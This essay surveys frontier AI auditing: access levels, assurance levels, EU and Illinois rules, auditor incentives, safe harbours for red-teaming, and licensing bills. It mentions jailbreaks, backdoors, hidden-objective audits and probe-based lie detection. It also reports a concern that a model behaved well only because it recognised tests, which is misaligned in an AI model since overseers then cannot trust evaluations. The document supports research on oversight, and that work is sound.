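A compliance audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards. These laws generally require a company to have a safety policy but don't specify how safe its models must be, so a company with a weak policy could pass every year.

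### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an auditor sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and some ability to retrain it. White-box access gives full access to those calculations. The paper treats information about the model and the time allowed separately from the access level, since an auditor with full access but only three days may not find much.

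**Queries** show how the model responds to the prompts the auditor tries. They are more useful if the provider switches off its filters, shows the model's written reasoning and supplies a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. The auditor can then tell whether the model can't answer a dangerous question or is only refusing to.

Access to token probabilities makes rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model gives a particular short answer once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor limited to queries would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to token probabilities, the auditor can calculate the answer's probability in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

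**Fine-tuning** access lets the auditor train away refusals and bring out hidden abilities. It matters most if outsiders will also be able to fine-tune the model.

**Weights and internal activity** give the auditor more ways to search for problems. As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations. An auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as those that tend to appear when the model states something false. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a slight change to the input or the activations would change the output, and use them to search for failures systematically instead of guessing at prompts.

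Access to **training data** lets the auditor check whether the provider filtered out dangerous material and whether test questions got into the training text. The auditor could also use the crawler's records to check the domains listed in a training-data summary.

**Documents and staff** are the main sources on how the company makes decisions, including who approved a release and whether anyone overrode a warning. They can also reveal models that the company uses only internally. Interviews matter because staff may not follow the written policy.

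### How much access is enough

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Charnock and colleagues cite the paper as finding that black-box methods do not reliably detect jailbreaks or backdoors. Jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and backdoors are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

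Black-box testing is difficult because there are too many possible prompts to try. If a trigger could be any three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possibilities, and an auditor testing a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, but acknowledges that such tests have identified real risks.

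Later experiments support the argument for some audits but not for others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team limited to queries did not. The comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

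Goyal and colleagues then ran their own experiments to compare access with two other resources, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's analysis model. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources together.

One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

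Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and a larger analysis model improved the estimates more than deeper access did. This is plausible because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

Access was decisive when the auditor had to detect cheating. In this task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The layers nearest the input were most useful for spotting these substitutions.

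Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit. When the models told kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but a larger analysis model did.

Most of the models in these experiments were tiny, and a better auditing method might learn more from the same resources. Still, the results are a reason not to set one access rule for every audit. A provider that won't give access to its model's internals could reasonably offer more queries for a fairness audit, but more queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor needed to know whether the provider was telling the truth.

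### Giving deep access securely

Giving auditors deep access to a model creates security risks. Someone who can see token probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's architecture. A malicious auditor could misuse a version without safeguards, and attackers could learn from a leaked report which safeguards fail. Auditors who work for several companies may also pass ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

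Auditors can run many of the deeper tests while the weights stay on the provider's servers, through an interface the provider offers for reading activations or fine-tuning a copy of the model. The provider can also issue accounts that expire automatically, log what the auditor does and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Companies already use similar arrangements when they let a potential buyer inspect confidential records before a merger.

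These arrangements protect the provider, but they may also let it watch the tests and train later models on the questions. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a processor, could protect both sides. The provider loads the model, the auditor loads the test, and each sees only the results they agreed to share. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried this with PySyft software, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

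Another possible method is zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a provider prove a statement about its model cryptographically without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computing to be practical at scale. With any of these methods, the auditor must also confirm that the model under test is the one the company sells.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for combining these kinds of audit. They define a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of what developers claim about safety and security, plus an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They count a model as frontier if it is no more than about a year behind the best.

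One argument for having auditors examine the whole company is that auditors who assess one model correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. The company might run a more dangerous model internally or loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. It might protect its public service well but leave the model weights exposed in a data centre. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might help with them in smaller steps when it runs as an agent.

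The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could support | What could still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions, with filters off; a few internal documents | One system shows no glaring problems | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
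| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, sample logs, computing records and interviews | The company's tests are repeatable and it followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed large training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
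| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several teams | The company is complying even if it has every reason to cheat | Unknown evasion methods; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

A higher level means more confidence in the finding, whether the finding is good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of querying the model produced no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and checked that staff followed the release procedure.

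Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say auditors should be free to choose their methods and widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it. Auditors should also state which model version and safeguards each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse if these change materially. They also recommend that governments require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and set up a body to oversee the auditors.

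### Cost, security and readiness

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. But even a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law. It would be a much heavier burden for a small company with a leading model, which the paper's definition would cover because it is based on capability rather than revenue. Audits also take time from safety and security staff, who may already be busy before a release.

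Security is a more serious objection, because the records that provide the most convincing evidence are often also the most valuable to a thief. One remedy in the paper is to divide sensitive information among several auditors. This limits the damage from a leak but makes it more likely that no auditor sees the whole company, which is the problem the proposal is meant to prevent. The paper relies on a lead auditor to combine the findings and take responsibility for them.

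Readiness is the main obstacle to the higher levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, given enough investment. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as apparently infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon. A law that required AAL-3 today would probably lead to reports that are labelled AAL-3 but lack the evidence to support it.

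The paper acknowledges that some other industries wouldn't call a review at AAL-1, the lowest level, an audit. A member of the public might also take the word to mean much more than a few weeks of testing. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain work if audits became compulsory, but they also know first-hand what current reviews miss.

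### Two outside reviews

According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that this might be because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the provider's full evaluation reports and transcripts could help outside evaluators tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They argue that more time would help too, since evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators have to rely on existing tests and can't repeat the ones that fail.

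The outside review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in 2026 was also short. Goyal and colleagues, who describe it as the only external investigation, report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Under these conditions, investigators may be able to check a company's account of what happened, but they can't test whether the model would do it again. The fixed list of questions also left the researchers little room to follow up anything unexpected.

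Short reviews can still be worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues note that pre-release tests by AISI and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed. But neither of these two reviews lasted even the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues consider typical of AAL-1.

### What the EU Code and the Illinois law require

The EU's Code of Practice and Illinois SB 315 both bring in outsiders, but for different jobs.

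| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| When | When assessing a model's risks | Every year from 2028 |
| Outsider's job | Test the model | Check compliance and assess internal controls |
| Access | "Adequate", with internal activity where appropriate | "All materials reasonably necessary" |
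| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | Not specified |
| Exceptions | The model is similar to a safe one, or no qualified evaluator is available | An equivalent federal audit can take its place |

Outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure during the drafting of the EU Code, and industry representatives opposed it, according to interface's *Position Statement*. The final text, in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This clause covers only model testing, not whether the provider followed its safety framework.

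A provider can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe", but the Code asks for less than proof. The provider must:

1. foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
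2. find that it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
3. know of no other difference or reason that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Outside evaluators may therefore never have tested either the reference model or the new one. The exemption shouldn't cover a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area, because such a model would fail the benchmark condition.

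The other exemption applies if the provider searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is the Code's example of a sufficient search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but the clause doesn't require it to delay the release.

The Code lists what evaluators might need, including activations, gradients, written reasoning, relevant training data, a computing budget and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. But much of the list applies only "as appropriate", which the Code defines to include best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. If they are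 right, two providers could both follow the Code even if one allowed only queries and the other gave full access to its model's internal activity.

Signing the voluntary Code doesn't prove that a provider complies with the AI Act. The text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) states that even following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but negotiators later removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

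In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit clause refers to "this Section", meaning Section 10, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15. Read literally, the clause would let an auditor approve a company that had failed to report such an incident, unless the company's own framework also promised to report it. By contrast, the act requires any federal audit that replaces the state one to cover incident reporting. Skadden reads the state audit more broadly, describing it as covering the act's obligations generally.

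Section 10 requires the developer to follow its published framework, so the auditor must compare the company's conduct with its promises. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should have to verify at least some public claims. The auditor must also examine part of the organisation, because the audit report must include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow the rules. The law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test a model.

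The act leaves the method largely to the auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI. An Illinois auditor will have to decide how many release decisions to sample and whether to repeat any of the company's tests. The auditor must also judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" and which deviations are "material", because the act defines neither term. If managers skipped a required safety approval for one release out of 20, one auditor might call it a material deviation and another a minor lapse.

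The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act and to any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause doesn't mention querying a model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that it needs to query the model to check whether a published test result is misleading, but a developer might reply that "materials" means documents.

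The first auditors may have little to examine, because the duty to publish and follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. An auditor who started that day would have no record of compliance with the Illinois requirement, although large developers should already have frameworks under California's law. The audit clause sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

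The auditor must describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, which should help readers judge how thorough the audit was. But the developer publishes the summary and makes the redactions, and state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that the public summary is fair. Illinois doesn't require this, so an auditor could sign a critical report and have no formal say in how the developer presents it.

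## Who may audit, who pays and how researchers are protected

In Illinois, each large developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Companies hire their financial auditors the same way, which creates a conflict of interest, because a company might not rehire an auditor that writes a harsh report. Banning fees that depend on the audit's findings solves only part of the problem. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the client for five years. Under the ban, the first year's fee is the same whatever the auditor concludes, but a critical report puts $4 million of future fees at risk. Other companies may also avoid an auditor known to be strict.

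### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit, and most hired a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

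The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study.

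The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
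4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

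| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants (auditors' compliance rate minus back-check rate) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

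About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, though they believe those readings were genuine.

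Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors started being paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

### What would carry over to AI

Pollution is easier to audit than an AI company because someone checking a pollution audit can take another sample from the same pipe and compare it with a legal limit. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether an AI developer followed its safety framework. A second team could still repeat a random sample of an AI auditor's model tests or reread some of the release records, but it would need the same confidential access as the first team, which adds to the security risk.

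The Gujarat regulator also punished polluters. In the year before the study, it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. More accurate audits gave plants a reason to clean up because a bad report could lead to punishment. An AI audit with no consequences might change very little.

Brundage and colleagues recommend less drastic safeguards for AI. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between industry and audit jobs would have a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool would be a levy on developers, with a public body choosing the auditors.

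Charities can also fund audits. METR, for example, has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. A charity-funded evaluator still depends on the company, because it needs permission to test an unreleased model and the company can refuse next time.

### Researchers who test without permission

Academics, journalists and hobbyists can test a released model through an ordinary account. The provider doesn't pay them, so they are in some ways more independent than a hired auditor. But they have no contract that gives them access or protects them from the provider.

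Providers' terms of service commonly ban attempts to get around safeguards or produce harmful content, but testing the safeguards often requires such attempts. A provider can respond by closing the account, sometimes automatically, which ends the research and may leave the researcher without a tool they need for other work. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted film scenes, as he and Gary Marcus described in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024.

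Researchers also worry about lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it isn't clear that testing a chatbot for racial bias counts as "security" research. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in an even weaker legal position.

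### The safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that providers make two promises to people who do good-faith safety research and follow rules for disclosing what they find: a legal promise not to sue them and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. To tell researchers from other users, a provider could let universities or other trusted bodies vet them in advance, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

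Providers have adopted parts of it. In August 2024, Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for ways around its safeguards and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a prompt that could defeat its biology safeguards, but participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes find faults, but the company chooses who takes part and may control what the public learns. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs fault-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement that AI providers can adopt.

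The EU's Code of Practice contains a stronger promise. Providers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the promise appears in a clause about evaluators whom the provider has selected by its own criteria and given free access, so someone testing from an ordinary account probably can't rely on it.

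The main objection to a broader safe harbour is that criminals could pose as researchers. A biologist testing whether a model will help make a pathogen may type the same prompts as someone who wants to make one. If the provider must investigate before suspending the account, a real attacker gains time. Leaks are also a problem, because anyone can use a published method of defeating safeguards until the provider blocks it. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the provider can't fix the copies people already have.

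These objections apply much more to the technical promise than to the legal one. A provider can decide whether to sue after the facts are known, and a person who used a model to cause harm would not qualify for protection. Advance vetting would reduce the risk of the technical promise, but it would favour researchers at well-known institutions. Providers could limit vetting to the most dangerous subjects and not require it for research such as testing whether a model writes worse references for women.

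### New York City's bias audits

Two earlier laws imposed outside audits on companies that use software to make decisions about people or to run large online services. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer can't use one unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity:

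impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

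The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool at all. The law also covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets that definition if, for example, its score counts for more than any other criterion. An employer could decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, and publish nothing. An applicant has no way to check this, so a missing report could mean that the employer is exempt, mistaken or hiding a bad result.

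New York City did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Laws on frontier models leave less room for this, because a company can't easily dispute its revenue or training compute. But vaguer clauses could have the same weakness. The Illinois act, for example, doesn't define "material" deviations.

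### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties began in August 2023. Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Auditors must have proven expertise but don't need a government licence.

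The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms had done most of the audits, and the reports gave outsiders far more detail about the platforms' procedures than they had before. The European Commission had already issued preliminary findings against X, formerly Twitter, in July 2024, before the reports came out. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

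Article 40 gives researchers that access. Those who meet certain conditions can study public data on a platform, including by collecting it themselves. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, such as a recommendation system's effect on teenagers. This second route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

Companies can obstruct even a legal right of access. The Commission found that X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, much as AI providers' terms restrict safety testing. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. The first fine came more than two years after the platforms' duties began. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services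 Act, so an academic who wants deeper access to a model still needs the provider's consent.

### Licensing, accreditation or neither

Governments can control who may audit through licensing or accreditation. Under licensing, nobody can do the work without a government's permission. Under accreditation, a recognised body checks auditors against a published standard. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers firms that certify companies' AI management systems, though it concerns procedures more than dangerous-capability tests. The EU similarly requires approval for the private bodies that certify medical devices. Without either system, the company or the market decides which auditors are good enough.

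The most detailed licensing proposal is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. However, the compliance auditor that a "large" developer would hire each year would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence. The developer and auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

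A "very large" developer would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets the threshold at over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The verifier would judge both whether the developer followed its own framework and whether its safeguards are adequate. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the government at the same time.

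To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests, methods and staff qualifications. The government would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the latter case, the organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give it a financial reason to report problems, which would partly offset its wish to be rehired.

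Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that evaluators would certify their own qualifications and that the department could never set standards for them.

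| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Qualification | Main check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | State certificate | Possible loss of certificate |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | State certificate | Back-checks and accuracy pay |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Expertise and independence, no licence | Published report |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | The developer | Demonstrated competence, no licence | Published report, with redactions |
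| FRONTIER Act, verifier | The developer | Federal licence | Possible loss of licence |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer, as critics read it | Registration and self-certification | No government standards |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His prediction fits what happened in Gujarat under the old rules, where auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements. The Gujarat case also shows that a licence isn't enough. The auditors had state certificates and could lose them for lying, but the regulator rarely checked their work. The FRONTIER Act would be stronger if the licensing office had to repeat a random sample of each verifier's tests.

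Anthropic has defended the draft but promised changes. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would be revised. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints, but Hashim reports no specific promise to add a licence. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further than the leaked draft by calling on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding.

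There are reasonable arguments against licensing auditors. A government could use licensing to exclude auditors it dislikes or to pressure a company, and a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire. But both bills would override the Illinois audit requirement, so from 2028 a weak federal rule could leave the country with less scrutiny than it would have without one.

California's SB 813, a bill backed by the non-profit Fathom, would have set up third-party panels to certify AI models and applications. Participation would have been voluntary, with some legal protection for companies that took part. The bill did not fully advance in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that its sponsor agreed in June 2026 to coordinate it with AB 1405, a bill on standards for independent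 assessors. Voluntary certification avoids forcing every company into an immature market, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to apply.

### Finding enough auditors

All these designs depend on having enough competent auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms worked on the plants, so random assignment gave each plant a real chance of getting a new auditor. Few organisations can test a frontier model's internals or judge whether a company's security would withstand a well-resourced spy agency. If only three were qualified, a developer would soon have worked with all of them, and the regulator would find it hard to strike one off.

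Independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse because many of the people who know how to test these models learned at the companies that build them. A two-year cooling-off period would keep former employees from auditing until some of their knowledge was out of date, but without one they could audit decisions made by recent colleagues. One compromise would let recent employees advise on methods but bar them from auditing their former employer.

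Several organisations can also share an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier hire specialists while remaining responsible for the result. A cybersecurity firm could then check how a developer protects its weights without needing expertise in biology.

The government also needs skilled people to judge the licence applications. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the office would be unprepared and underpowered, which could delay the whole scheme. The largest developers' duty to hire a verifier would begin no sooner than a year after the office first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work, so if no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin.

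## Trade secrets, free speech and vagueness as limits on disclosure

A disclosure law carries legal risk whether it demands a lot of detail or a little. Suppose it requires developers to name every source that supplied more than 1% of their training data. Developers would know what to publish, but one of them might have to reveal an archive that no rival had thought of using. They would reveal much less if the law required only a general description of sources, but then a developer couldn't tell whether "public internet data" is enough, and an official would struggle to prove that it isn't.

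Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes both complaints about California's AB 2013. It sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a short, general disclosure the next day. It then asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026.

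California argued that xAI couldn't sue because it faced no real threat of enforcement. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal disagreed, partly because the state wouldn't rule out action against the company. But he found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

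xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives legal data as an example. Many developers might train on material from court websites, but some might also use less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, or assemble their own collection of briefs. A rival that learned about these sources could go and get the same material. Sizes would help rivals see what they lacked, and cleaning methods would show which data xAI considered most useful.

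Bernal did not have to decide whether forcing xAI to publish such secrets would be a taking, because xAI hadn't shown that it had any. Ninth Circuit precedent requires a company to identify a secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field, and xAI had mostly described what AI companies do. It never alleged that its datasets were unique or meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, so xAI can try again with better evidence. It might not have to reveal the secrets publicly, since courts can seal evidence, and xAI's own motion cites a court order protecting OpenAI's training data.

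xAI has a better argument about its older models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that a takings claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but covers models released since January 2022. xAI had already released Grok-1 and Grok-2 by then. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew what the state would require.

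### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome often depends on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech outside commerce | A compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Restrictions on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
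| *Zauderer* (1985) | Compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. Under *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about reports from drug manufacturers, that test generally applies when a law makes a company speak directly to the public, unless the speech is commercial. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably does concern commercial speech, because the summaries give customers information about a product they use or might use. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

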